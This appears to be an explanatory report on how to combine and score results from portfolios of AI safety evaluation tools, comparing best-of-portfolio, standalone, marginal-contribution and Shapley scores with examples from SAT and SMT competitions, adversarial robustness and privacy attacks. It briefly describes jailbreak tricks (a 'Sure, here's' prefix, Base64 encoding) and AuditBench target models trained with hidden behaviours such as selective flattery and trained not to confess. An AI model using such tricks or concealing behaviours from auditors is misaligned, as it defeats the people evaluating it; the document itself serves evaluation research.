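# How to score and combine portfolios of AI safety evaluation tools

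## One results table and three ways to report it

Developers test an AI model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before they release it, and they rarely rely on one tool. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card (a document describing a model and the tests the laboratory ran) whose contents list includes outside red-teamers, adaptive attackers, a live bug bounty, a review of the training data and an automated behavioural audit. Each produces its own results, which someone has to combine into a report.

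An assessor can report the results of several tools in three obvious ways. They can count a failure wherever any tool found one, work out what each tool added to the others, or list each tool's results separately and leave the combining to the reader. Depending on the method, one assessor can rank a tool at the top and another can conclude from the same data that it contributed nothing.

A *method* is one evaluation tool run in a stated way with a stated budget, so an attack program with one try per request and the same program with a hundred tries count as two methods. A *test case* is one item on which a method may or may not find a failure, such as a harmful request, a property to verify, or a model with a planted behaviour. The methods in one assessment make up its *portfolio*. The *results table* is the grid of methods against test cases, and all the scores in dispute are calculated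 from it.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

*Red-teaming* means attacking a model on purpose to make it misbehave. The attacker, a person or a program, takes a list of harmful requests and disguises or rewrites them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two simple examples: telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", and encoding the request in Base64, which turns text into a string of characters that looks unreadable. A *judge* then decides whether each response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for certain words, or another language model. The *attack success rate* is the share of requests for which the judge finds a failure, and it depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

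We want to know whether a response broke the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the judge's verdict is a stand-in for that, and often a poor one. The same applies to the other tools that rely on judges, so a "yes" in the results table records only a judge's verdict.

Behavioural evaluations put a model in a situation and record what it does. A widely used one is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic started and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains. Its input is a set of short written scenarios called seeds. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation, lists more than 170 built-in seeds. An auditor model turns each seed into a conversation with the model under test, the target. It invents a user, writes the target's standing instructions, and continues the conversation for up to 30 turns by default. When the target resists, the auditor returns to an earlier point and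 tries a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 built-in dimensions, such as unprompted flattery. To enter these results in a table, somebody has to choose the score at which a transcript counts as a failure, and moving that threshold from 5 to 7 can change the whole row even though the model is the same.

An *auditing agent* has a vaguer job. It receives a model and some tools and has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with the model. Measuring how well such agents do requires models with known faults, so researchers plant the faults themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into a language model, each in four different ways, to make 56 target models, and also trained the targets not to confess. One of the behaviours is to give gushing feedback to researchers from Anthropic and ordinary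 feedback to everyone else. The agent talks to the target, uses its tools, keeps a research log and ends with at most ten guesses. A classifier checks whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. *AuditBench* tested 13 sets of tools, each 16 times on every target, for a total of more than eleven thousand audits. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary chat alone and more than half the time with the best tools. Each cell of the results table is a fraction out of sixteen, so here too someone has to decide what fraction counts as "found".

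*Formal verification*, unlike the other methods, can end in a proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's annual contest, in which a verifier receives a network, a property and a time limit. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a typical property is that its answer for a given image stays the same when every pixel may change by up to some small amount ε. The verifier either proves that this holds for every permitted change, finds a counterexample (an altered image that the network misreads), or runs out of time. A counterexample goes into the results table as a failure found. A proof and a timeout both leave the cell empty, even though a proof rules out failure within the permitted changes and a timeout leaves the question open. Whether proofs and attacks belong in one score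 is also disputed. The networks tested are small compared with language models.

### Why solver competitions had the problem first

A *solver* is a program that tackles hard logical or mathematical puzzles. The best-known kind, the SAT solver, takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Researchers compare solvers in competitions. The organisers collect puzzles, called instances, run every solver on every instance under the same time limit, and publish a results table.

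*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 solvers in the main track faced 400 instances, with 5,000 seconds for each. AE-Kissat-MAB won overall by solving 327 instances. It also won on formulas with a solution, but missed the top three on formulas without one. CaDiCaL-SC2025 won on formulas without a solution and missed the top three on the others. The organisers' stated goals are to promote solver development, gather new hard instances and evaluate the state of the art. A list of winners is fine for promotion, but it understates the state of the art if different entrants are good at different things.

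The organisers' answer was the *virtual best solver*, an imagined solver that picks the best entrant for each instance. CRIL, a computer science laboratory at the Université d'Artois that hosts the results of another solver competition, describes it as a perfect oracle or, equivalently, as all the entrants running in parallel. In one 2024 category of 208 instances, the best real entrant solved 160 and the virtual best solver solved 175, leaving 33 that no entrant solved. CRIL traces the idea to a 2001 article by Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner on theorem-proving systems.

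A safety assessor who counts a test case as failed when at least one method made it fail is computing the same quantity, here called the *best-of-portfolio result*. However, a solver competition uses the instances to evaluate the solvers, while a safety assessment uses the tools mostly to evaluate the model. Each column of the results table holds what the assessors know about the model on one test case, and each row holds what they know about one method. An argument that works for ranking rows may therefore not work for judging a model by its columns.

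### Ten test cases and three methods

The results table comes from an invented assessment that uses three methods on ten test cases, say ten harmful requests. Methods A and B are near-copies, perhaps two versions of one attack program, while C works on a different principle. An F means the method found a failure on that test case.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
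| A | F | F | F | F | F | F | – | – | – | – |
| B | F | F | F | F | F | F | – | – | – | – |
| C | – | – | – | – | – | – | F | F | – | – |

The function perf(S) counts the test cases on which at least one method in the set S finds a failure. The best-of-portfolio result is perf({A, B, C}) = 8. The other two scores are for individual methods, and *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues) gives their standard definitions. Method i's *standalone result* is the number of test cases on which it finds a failure by itself, perf({i}). Its *marginal contribution* is how much the portfolio's score falls when only that method is removed, perf(S) − perf(S without i).

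| Method | Standalone result | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 − 8 = 0 |
| B | 6 | 8 − 8 = 0 |
| C | 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

A reader who sees only the 8 learns that the model failed on eight of ten requests, but not whether those failures occurred across all the attacks or only after one unusual attack.

The standalone results of 6, 6 and 2 don't show that A and B found the same six failures. A reader who sees only these results will probably conclude that A and B are each three times as good as C. Three methods with these results could together cover as few as six test cases or as many as all ten.

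The marginal contributions of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 2, which reverse the ranking and make C look like the only method worth having. Dropping either A or B alone leaves the count at 8, but dropping both reduces it to 2.

Fréchette and colleagues make both complaints about how solvers are scored. They argue that standalone results wrongly reward near-clones, and that marginal contributions penalise sets of similar solvers even when a portfolio would do much worse without any of them. In one track of the 2014 SAT competition, two versions of the solver Riss were like A and B. Each solved 172 of 300 instances and had a marginal contribution of zero. Fréchette and colleagues prefer the *Shapley value*, which averages a method's marginal contribution over every order in which the methods could be added.

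No method found a failure in cases 9 and 10. This is called a *clean result*, and it is ambiguous. The model may be safe on those two requests, all three methods may be too weak, or they may all try the wrong kind of attack. The grid looks the same whichever is true. If the methods are missing failures, the portfolio has a *coverage gap*, which is a kind of failure that none of its methods, or only one, would find. Cases 7 and 8 may be a milder gap, because only C found failures there. Without C, they would have looked as clean as 9 and 10.

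### What the report is for

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. Much of the disagreement about scoring seems to come from people having different uses for the report in mind without saying so. Four uses come up often.

One use of the results is to decide whether to release a model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers of the most advanced models, has signatories evaluate a model and go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. The evaluation methods can include benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains such a decision. The company compared the model with an earlier one "across our evaluation portfolio" and applied the same expanded biological safeguards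 that it had applied to two other recent models. For a decision like that, whether a serious failure exists matters more than which tool found it.

A series of results, such as Anthropic's Petri runs on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, is useful for comparing models only if the test methods stay the same. Suppose last year's model failed six test cases under methods A and B. This year's model behaves identically, but the assessor has since added method C, and the best-of-portfolio result is now eight. The model looks worse because the testing got better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They suggest that no medical journal would accept such a comparison, but they find similar mismatches to be common in red-teaming studies.

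A laboratory may also want to know which tools to keep, buy or improve. The auditing-agent experiments in *AuditBench* (2026) address this by measuring each tool's "marginal value", which is easily confused with marginal contribution. Every agent can chat with the target, and marginal value is how much better an agent does with a given tool than with chat alone. This measures what a tool adds to a bare minimum, whereas marginal contribution is the loss from removing a tool from the full portfolio. Method A, for example, finds six failures on its own, but the full portfolio still finds every failure without it.

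Finally, the scoring formula affects who gets credit, which matters because toolmakers enter competitions partly for the ranking. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven verifiers in 2025 and report that an alternative scoring scheme would have swapped fifth and sixth place. The choice of formula matters more when some tools are near-copies of others. Suppose A was submitted first. While the portfolio holds only A and C, A's marginal contribution is 8 − 2 = 6. When another team submits B, which is A with small changes, it falls to zero, although A still finds every failure it found before.

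## The case for reporting the best result of the whole portfolio

In the ten-request example, no single method found more than six failures, but the best-of-portfolio result was eight. The main argument for reporting the eight comes from computer security. Someone who wants a harmful answer can use any method and switch when one fails, so the model is only as safe on each request as it is against the strongest method for that request.

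### An attacker can use any method

Researchers worked this argument out while testing image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a classifier go wrong, such as a photograph with small changes to its pixels. In the late 2010s researchers published many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers soon broke most of them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) blamed much of this on how hard it is to test security. Designers who have put a lot of work into a defence run some standard attacks, see them fail, and easily conclude that the defence works.

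Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because a defence works only if no attack gets past it. Nobody can try every attack. They advise assuming an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack, and testing one's own defence as that adversary would. They also warn that no attack is strongest against every model, because each relies on assumptions about the model. The best attack on one model can do badly on another, so an assessor cannot run a single attack and ignore the rest.

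The argument has some force even without an attacker. Suppose a system fails one time in a billion. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas a deliberate search may well succeed. If a determined search finds no failure, that is strong evidence that one won't occur by chance either. But when a red-teamer gets a model to misbehave through a carefully planned conversation, the assessor learns little about how often it misbehaves with ordinary users. For something like unprompted flattery, frequency matters and nobody is choosing a method to elicit it, so there is much less reason to take the worst case.

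"Any method" also needs limits. Carlini and colleagues want every evaluation to have a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attack that violates it may be good research, but they don't count it as breaking the defence. In a safety assessment, the threat model determines which methods belong in the portfolio. If outsiders can only type messages to a model, a failure found by altering the model's internal numbers shouldn't raise the count. It would belong in an assessment of what happens if someone steals the model.

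### The maximum for each test case, then the sum

Let x(m, t) be 1 if method m found a failure on test case t, and 0 if it didn't. The best-of-portfolio result for a set of methods S is

perf(S) = Σₜ max{ x(m, t) : m in S }

The portfolio's score is found by taking the maximum in each column of the results table and then adding up those maxima. The order matters, because adding up each row first and then taking the largest total gives the score of the strongest single method, which is 6 in the example. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same calculation from the defender's side, counting the inputs on which every attack against the classifier fails. They call this count strictly more useful than a separate score for each attack, although they admit that the result for the strongest single attack is often very close to it in practice.

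Adding a method can never lower this score, and adding an exact copy of a method leaves it unchanged. An average has neither property. The three methods in the example find an average of 4.7 failures each. If the assessor adds three more copies of method C, the average falls to 3.3, although the model and its failures are unchanged.

Averages can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose an assessor runs three methods on models X and Y, using the same ten test cases for both. On X, all three methods find failures on the same three cases. On Y, each method finds failures on two cases, and no two methods find failures on the same case.

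| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found by method 1 | cases 1, 2, 3 | cases 1, 2 |
| Failures found by method 2 | cases 1, 2, 3 | cases 3, 4 |
| Failures found by method 3 | cases 1, 2, 3 | cases 5, 6 |
| Average over methods | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Strongest single method | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Best-of-portfolio result | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An attacker with all three methods gets six harmful answers from Y and only three from X, and even an attacker with two of the methods gets four from Y. Yet Y looks safer than X by both the average and the strongest single method. The average is accurate for an attacker who picks one method at random, tries it and gives up. Many casual users are probably like that, but they aren't the people a developer worries about most.

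### Re-testing published defences

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) turned the worst-case idea into a standard tool called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks, three that use the network's internals and one that uses only its outputs. An image counts as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it. The settings are the same for every model, so the designers of a defence can't choose how hard to attack it.

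Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than fifty models from 35 papers. They measured *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Of the 49 models with no random component, 48 scored lower than the original papers had reported. Thirteen scored more than ten percentage points lower, and eight of those more than thirty points lower, including one that went from 64% to zero. The remaining model scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its designers had tested it with an attack that needed much more computation. All nine tests of defences with a random component also gave lower scores than reported, seven of them by more than ten points.

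Much of this came from better attacks rather than from combining them, since one of the four attacks alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 45 of the 49 models. The results for three of the defences, listed here by designer, show what combining the attacks added. The figures are robust accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four combined |
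|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and others (2019) | 62.5 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 68.7 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| Xiao and others (2020) | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On the first defence, as on most of the models, the combination beat the best single attack by less than a quarter of a point. On the second, about one image in a hundred survived the best attack but fell to another. On the third, the FAB attack broke nothing, since the classifier's accuracy was 79.3% both under FAB and with no attack. The strongest attack there was Square, which had been the weakest on the first defence.

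The portfolio mostly protected against choosing the wrong attack. Nobody knew beforehand which attack would be the strong one, and a wrong guess could give a much weaker result. Croce and Hein calculated the largest gap between each attack and the best one on any single model. The gap was under 12 points for the most reliable attack and 59, 70 and 89 points for the other three.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it caught on. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defended models and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. Accuracy under AutoAttack stays comparable from year to year because the attacks are fixed, while the best known accuracy can change when somebody invents a stronger attack. Carlini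 and colleagues had already argued that if later work cuts a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, everyone should cite the 80%, because the original result was wrong.

Small studies have also begun to run more than one attack, though not always in a useful combination. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately simple comparison that students can reproduce, cites this literature to justify running two attacks, FGSM and PGD. But Croce and Hein describe FGSM as a weaker version of PGD, so FGSM probably adds little. Carlini and colleagues warn against running several nearly identical attacks and prefer one attack of each kind.

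### The same score in solver competitions

Researchers who build solvers arrived at the same formula without any attacker in mind. Sutcliffe and Suttner's 2001 article, which CRIL credits with the idea, described a "state-of-the-art system" that could solve any problem solvable by at least one existing theorem prover. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown report in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* that over the next few years other researchers called much the same thing an ideal portfolio or an oracle. As far as Cameron and colleagues know, the name "virtual best solver" dates from the 2009 SAT Competition.

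The 2009 results show why a list of winners wasn't enough. *The SAT 2009 competition results* (Le Berre, Roussel and colleagues, 2009) puts the virtual best solver at the top of each table. In the first stage, the best entrant solved 164 puzzles from practical applications, and the virtual best solver solved 196. The figures were 131 and 194 for hand-crafted puzzles, and 365 and 459 for random ones. A side contest was restricted to versions of MiniSat with small changes. *SAT 2009 Competition* (SAT Competition, 2009) reports that the best version solved 149 of 292 puzzles and the virtual best solver 169. Combining near-copies can evidently help more than combining methods A and B in the ten-request example, which overlapped completely. Some of these gaps may be due to luck, because the virtual best solver gets credit for any solver's lucky run.

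Xu, Hutter and colleagues, in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, treat the winner and the virtual best solver as two measures of the state of the art. In the 2011 competition, the two differed by 13 to 22 percentage points, depending on the category. Xu and colleagues object, however, that nobody can use the virtual best solver on a new puzzle, because the right solver is known only after all of them have tried. Their own program, which had to choose in advance, closed 28% to 90% of the gap.

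This objection mostly doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't need to know in advance which method will work. They can try all of them and keep the answer they wanted, provided that they have the resources to make the attempts and can recognise a good answer. But a novice asking for dangerous technical instructions may be unable to tell correct ones from nonsense.

### Methods with similar scores can find different failures

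Combining methods is worthwhile only if they find different failures. Some recent evidence comes from privacy testing. A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to tell whether a particular record, such as a hospital discharge form, was in a model's training data. Auditors use these attacks to measure how much a model leaks. In this report's terms, each training record is a test case, and the model fails the test if the attack correctly identifies the record as training data.

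Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, compared seven such attacks on five datasets, three of images and two of shopping and hospital records. For each dataset, they trained a model on 15,000 records and held out another 15,000, so they could count both correct finds and false alarms. Most of the attacks involve randomness, so they built each one six times with different random seeds. In the main comparison, they set every run to raise a false alarm on 10% of the held-out records.

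Wang and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of records that both attacks found by the number that at least one of them found. If two attacks each find 700 records and share 400 of them, they find 1,000 in total and the overlap is 0.4. An auditor who used only one would miss 300 of the 1,000. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, most pairs of attacks had an overlap below 0.4 when the researchers counted every record that an attack found in at least one of its six runs. When they counted only records that an attack found in all six, the overlap was generally below 0.1. These differences were hard to see in the overall scores, because single runs of four leading attacks each judged about 57% to 60% of the records correctly.

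Low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Two attacks that each flagged one record in ten at random would both find some training records, but rarely the same ones. Even two runs of the same attack had an average overlap below 0.4. A better test is whether combining attacks still helps when the number of false alarms stays the same.

Wang and colleagues did this with the four leading attacks and a much stricter limit, allowing false alarms on only 0.1% of the unseen records. The table gives the share of training records found on each image dataset. In the last two columns, an attack counts as finding a record only if all six of its runs flagged it.

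| Dataset | Best single run | Best attack, six runs agreeing | Four attacks pooled, six runs of each agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2% | 10.8% | 28.0% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

On the first two datasets, adding different attacks helped more than repeating one attack. With the rate of false alarms held fixed, luck can't easily explain that difference. On CINIC-10, however, pooling did worse than the best attack alone, while a different rule, which accepted a record if most of an attack's six runs flagged it, reached 1.4%. The gains therefore depend on the data and on how the auditor combines the runs. The classifiers were also fairly small, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

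Wang and colleagues note that several open-source privacy toolkits include more than one attack but typically run each attack once and report an overall figure for it. They warn auditors that a record that looks private in such a report may be vulnerable to another attack, or to a second run of the same one.

### Not knowing which method did the work

As the ten-request example showed, a single best-of-portfolio number hides which method found the failures. The 8 could come from a trick that anyone can copy from a website or from an expert's month of work. The argument for reporting the number anyway is that the release decision doesn't depend on the method. A model that will give out instructions for making a weapon isn't ready for release, whichever tool extracted them. This is clearly right if the adversary is infinitely thorough, because they will eventually find the month-long method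 too.

Most real attackers have limits, and a developer might reasonably treat a failure that takes a month of expert work differently from one that takes a minute. The reply therefore works best when every method in the portfolio is within reach of the attackers in the threat model. An assessor who isn't sure about that can calculate the score twice, once for the methods that take little effort and once for all of them. If A and B took little effort and C took a lot, the two scores in the ten-request example would be 6 and 8.

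The reply also covers only the release decision. If the model is not released, someone has to repair it, and for that they need to know what broke it. Carlini and colleagues ask for both the worst case for each input and a list of the attacks with their settings. They also compare attacks with each other to check the testing. An attack that uses only a network's outputs shouldn't do better than one that uses its internals. When it does, the defence is probably interfering with the other attacks without making the network much harder to fool. The defence by Xiao and others fits this pattern. The combined figure of 18.5% was enough to reject the 52.4% its designers had reported, but only the separate columns suggested why they had overestimated the defence.

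## The case for reporting what each method adds

The best-of-portfolio result doesn't show who deserves credit for it, and standalone results can credit the wrong people. At the 2011 SAT Competition, a program called ppfolio won 16 medals, although it couldn't solve any problem without other people's solvers.

### A prize for running other people's solvers

Olivier Roussel, one of the competition's organisers, wrote ppfolio to set a minimum standard that cleverer programs ought to beat. He explains on his CRIL page about ppfolio that it only starts several existing solvers at the same time. He chose five from the results of the 2009 competition, taking the best solver for each of three kinds of puzzle and adding a second if it solved at least ten puzzles that the best one had missed. The parallel version ran them on separate processor cores and won 11 medals. The sequential version ran three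 solvers on one core, giving each a third of the time, and won five medals, although Roussel hadn't expected it to do well.

That year's SAT Competition awarded medals in 18 categories. The organisers ranked solvers on three kinds of puzzle, and for each kind they made separate rankings for formulas with a solution, formulas without one, and both together. As announced beforehand, they made each ranking twice, once by elapsed time, which favours programs that use every available core, and once by total processor time, which favours programs that use less computation. Xu and colleagues counted 23 medals, seven of them gold, for ppfolio and 3S, a more sophisticated program that also combined existing solvers.

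Roussel wrote that the solvers inside ppfolio were "the actual solvers to deserve a medal". In *The International SAT Solver Competitions*, the organisers Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues call a portfolio of previous winners an easy way to do well, but point out that by construction it can't solve anything that existing solvers can't. In a results table that includes the solvers it contains, ppfolio has a high standalone result and a marginal contribution of about zero.

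Someone who just wants puzzles solved might still well prefer ppfolio to any of the five solvers inside it. Similarly, a company that bundled five public attack programs could beat each of them on standalone results, and a laboratory might be glad to buy the bundle. But a funder who wants new kinds of attack should probably pay the people who wrote the five programs, or someone with an idea for a sixth program.

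One response is to ban bundles. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers by then allowed programs combining solvers from different groups only in a separate track, mainly to encourage people to write new solvers. They also admitted that the rule could discourage cooperation, because solver authors often build on each other's code, and planned to revise it. A ban also doesn't change how the remaining entrants are ranked, even though many of them solve nearly the same puzzles.

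### What the portfolio loses without a solver

Xu and colleagues wanted to change the score. They imagine two entrants. One is a slightly improved version of MiniSAT, a popular solver that many teams modify, and it does well on most puzzles. The other, which they call NewSAT, does badly on most puzzles but solves some that no other solver can. The improved MiniSAT has a good chance of a medal even if it adds almost nothing to what existing solvers could already do, while NewSAT might not get past the preliminary round.

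The competition had already tried to reward solvers like NewSAT. In 2005 and 2007 it used "purse" scoring, which gave extra credit for puzzles that other solvers couldn't solve. In one 2007 category, a solver called TTS solved 39 puzzles and took silver ahead of Minisat, which solved 72, because TTS had solved 12 that no other solver could solve. The organisers dropped purse scoring for 2009.

Xu and colleagues instead asked how much worse a working portfolio would do without one of its solvers. They used their program SATzilla, which measures features of a puzzle, such as its size, and predicts which solver will do best on it. They built SATzilla from the 2011 entrants that weren't themselves portfolios, then compared it with versions that each lacked one solver. The drop in the percentage of puzzles solved was the missing solver's marginal contribution.

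Counting how many puzzles each solver handles for the portfolio can overstate what that solver adds. On randomly generated puzzles, the solver EagleUP accounted for 51.3% of everything SATzilla solved. Without EagleUP, the share of puzzles SATzilla solved would have fallen by only 2.2 percentage points, because other solvers could solve nearly all the same ones.

The largest contributors were often not the medal winners. Among hand-crafted puzzles, the solver Sol came 11th of 24 in the official ranking, yet SATzilla lost 8.1 points (about 18 puzzles) without it, more than without any other solver. Among puzzles from practical applications, the winner, Glucose 2, contributed 0.4 points, while MPhaseSAT64, which came ninth of 26, contributed 1.6. The solvers together could solve about 253 of the application puzzles, so those contributions amount to one puzzle and four, and the difference is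 more likely to be luck than Sol's result is.

Two solvers had slightly negative contributions, so SATzilla did better without them. Adding a method can't lower the best-of-portfolio result, but an actual selector can pick the wrong solver, and each extra option gives it another chance to choose badly. Similarly, some AI auditing tools make the investigators who use them less successful.

Xu and colleagues suggested "uniqueness" medals for the solvers that contribute most, and a guaranteed place in the final round for any entrant that solves a puzzle no other can. An AI company could calculate a red team's contribution the same way when deciding whether to renew its contract.

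### Competitions that adopted the idea

LIACS's *Sparkle SAT Challenge 2018* (2018) made marginal contribution the official score. LIACS, the computer science institute of Leiden University, had teams submit solvers, combined them into a selector, and ranked each solver by how much the selector needed it. The measure of performance was a penalty: the time taken on each puzzle, or twice the time limit if the puzzle remained unsolved. A solver's contribution was

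log₁₀( penalty without the solver / penalty with it )

or zero if the selector did no worse without it. The organisers then divided each contribution by the total so that the shares added up to 100%.

They did the calculation twice, once for the working selector and once for the virtual best solver, a perfect selector that always makes the best choice. These are some of the figures from the last interim leaderboard, in April 2018.

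| Solver | Share of contributions, working selector | Share of contributions, perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| Lingeling | 32.1% | 16.8% |
| CaDiCaL | 16.2% | 17.9% |
| Dimetheus | 1.4% | 0.0006% |

Removing Lingeling raised the working selector's penalty by about 30%, but the perfect selector's by less than 10%. The perfect selector could replace most of what Lingeling did by choosing among the remaining solvers. A solver's credit therefore depends partly on how well somebody else's selector chooses. LIACS based the official ranking on the working selector to measure contributions to the "real state of the art".

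For AI assessments, the right version depends on who chooses the tools. If the assessor runs every method on every test case, the perfect version fits because there is nothing to select. If an auditing agent decides which tools to use, the working version is closer to what happens.

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for *SMT solvers*, took up the idea in a smaller way. SMT solvers resemble SAT solvers, but their formulas can also involve things like numbers and text strings. The competition has a separate division for each group of logics, and from 2014 to 2018 it gave an overall prize for the sum of a solver's scores across divisions. In *14th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2019)*, Hadarean, Hyvarinen and colleagues (2019) replaced this prize with two awards because the result had come to depend on how many divisions a solver entered. "Biggest lead" goes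 to the solver that beat its closest rival by the most in any division. "Largest contribution" goes to "the solver that would be most missed".

The current formulas are in the rules by Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*. Biggest lead compares the number of puzzles solved by the winner, n₁, with the runner-up's number, n₂:

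lead = (n₁ + 1) / (n₂ + 1)

Largest contribution is the fraction of the virtual best solver's score that disappears with solver i:

contribution = 1 − perf(S without i) / perf(S)

The organisers then adjust it for the size of the division. In the ten-request example, before that adjustment, C's contribution is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25, and A and B each contribute zero. A and B tie for first place with six failures each, so the lead is 7/7 = 1, the lowest possible. Neither formula gives A or B any credit for finding most of the failures.

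In 2025, six years after replacing their general score with a measure of what each solver adds, the organisers brought back an overall ranking and kept the two awards. Bobot, Déharbe and colleagues (2025), in *20th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2025)*, explain that the organisers also wanted to recognise solvers that do well across many divisions. The 2026 version squares the fraction of puzzles solved in each division, so a solver can't easily win by entering everything. One wrong answer makes a solver's score for that division negative, and the penalty is as large as the credit for solving two similar divisions completely.

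The organisers have also addressed near-copies directly. Since 2019, a solver built on another team's work has needed a name that starts with the original's name. In 2025 they began requiring teams to submit the original as well, to show what the changes had achieved. Under the 2026 rules, a derived solver can win a division only if its penalty score is at least 10% better than the original's. Winterer and colleagues argue that if the improvement is marginal, the original deserves the credit. They still publish the derived solver's results, because small changes can be informative.

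Red-teamers could easily copy the requirement to submit the original. A team that modifies a public attack program could run both versions on the same requests. The 10% threshold is more arbitrary, and comparing each solver with the one it was built from doesn't detect similar solvers built from the same original. Froleyks and colleagues found that two entrants to the 2020 SAT Competition, by different authors, behaved almost identically because both had started from the same older solver. In principle, each could have beaten that solver by 10% with the same improvement.

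### Near-copies that cancel each other out

Xu and colleagues found near-copies in their own data that lowered each other's measured contributions, as A and B do in the ten-request example. Two versions of a solver called March contributed 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points separately, but 4.0 points as a pair. Six solvers that used local search, which improves a trial answer step by step, contributed 22.5 points as a group, but none contributed more than 4.9 individually. Reporting figures for groups helps, but somebody has to choose which groups to test, because 33 solvers can form more than eight billion sets.

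Froleyks and colleagues added solvers one at a time, starting with the one that had solved the most puzzles, 264, and then choosing whichever solved the most new ones. The second solver, CaDiCaL-alluip, added 22 puzzles and the third added 10. After 11 solvers, they had covered all 316 puzzles that any solver had solved. Another version of CaDiCaL-alluip, with running times more than 99.9% similar by the organisers' measure, got no credit. If it had been added second, it would presumably have received credit for nearly all of the 22 puzzles instead.

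### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members, removes the dependence on order by using all the orders. For a portfolio of n methods, method i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [ perf(B_π ∪ {i}) − perf(B_π) ]

where π runs over the n! possible orders and B_π is the set of methods that come before i in that order. With three methods there are six orders. The table gives the number of new failures that each method finds when its turn comes.

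| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Fréchette and colleagues point out that the two older scores each cover only one position in the order in which methods are added. A standalone result is what a method adds when it comes first, and a marginal contribution is what it adds when it comes last. The Shapley value averages what the method adds over all possible orders.

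They also give a more formal argument. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the portfolio's result. In the example, 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, whereas the standalone results add up to 14 and the marginal contributions to 2.
- Dummy player: a method that adds nothing to any set of other methods scores zero.
- Symmetry: two methods that add the same amount to every set of other methods get the same score.
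- Additivity: if an assessor scores two batches of test cases separately and adds the results, each method gets the same total as it would if the assessor had scored both batches together.

Anyone who accepts all four properties has to accept the Shapley value. Dummy player and additivity seem hard to object to here. Symmetry is more debatable, because it rules out giving A more credit than B for being invented first.

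The formula looks expensive, since ten methods already have more than 3.6 million possible orders. But when each cell of the results table simply records whether the method found a failure, there is a shortcut. By additivity, we can take one test case at a time. Suppose k methods found a failure on it. Whichever of those k comes first in a given order raises the score from 0 to 1, and the others then add nothing. Each of them comes first in an equal share of the orders, so each gets 1/k. If kₜ is the number of methods that found a failure on test case t, then

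φᵢ = Σ 1/kₜ, summed over the test cases on which method i found a failure.

The methods that found a failure split the credit for it equally. A and B both found cases 1 to 6, so each gets 6 × ½ = 3. Only C found cases 7 and 8, so it gets 2. No method gets credit for cases 9 and 10, because none found them.

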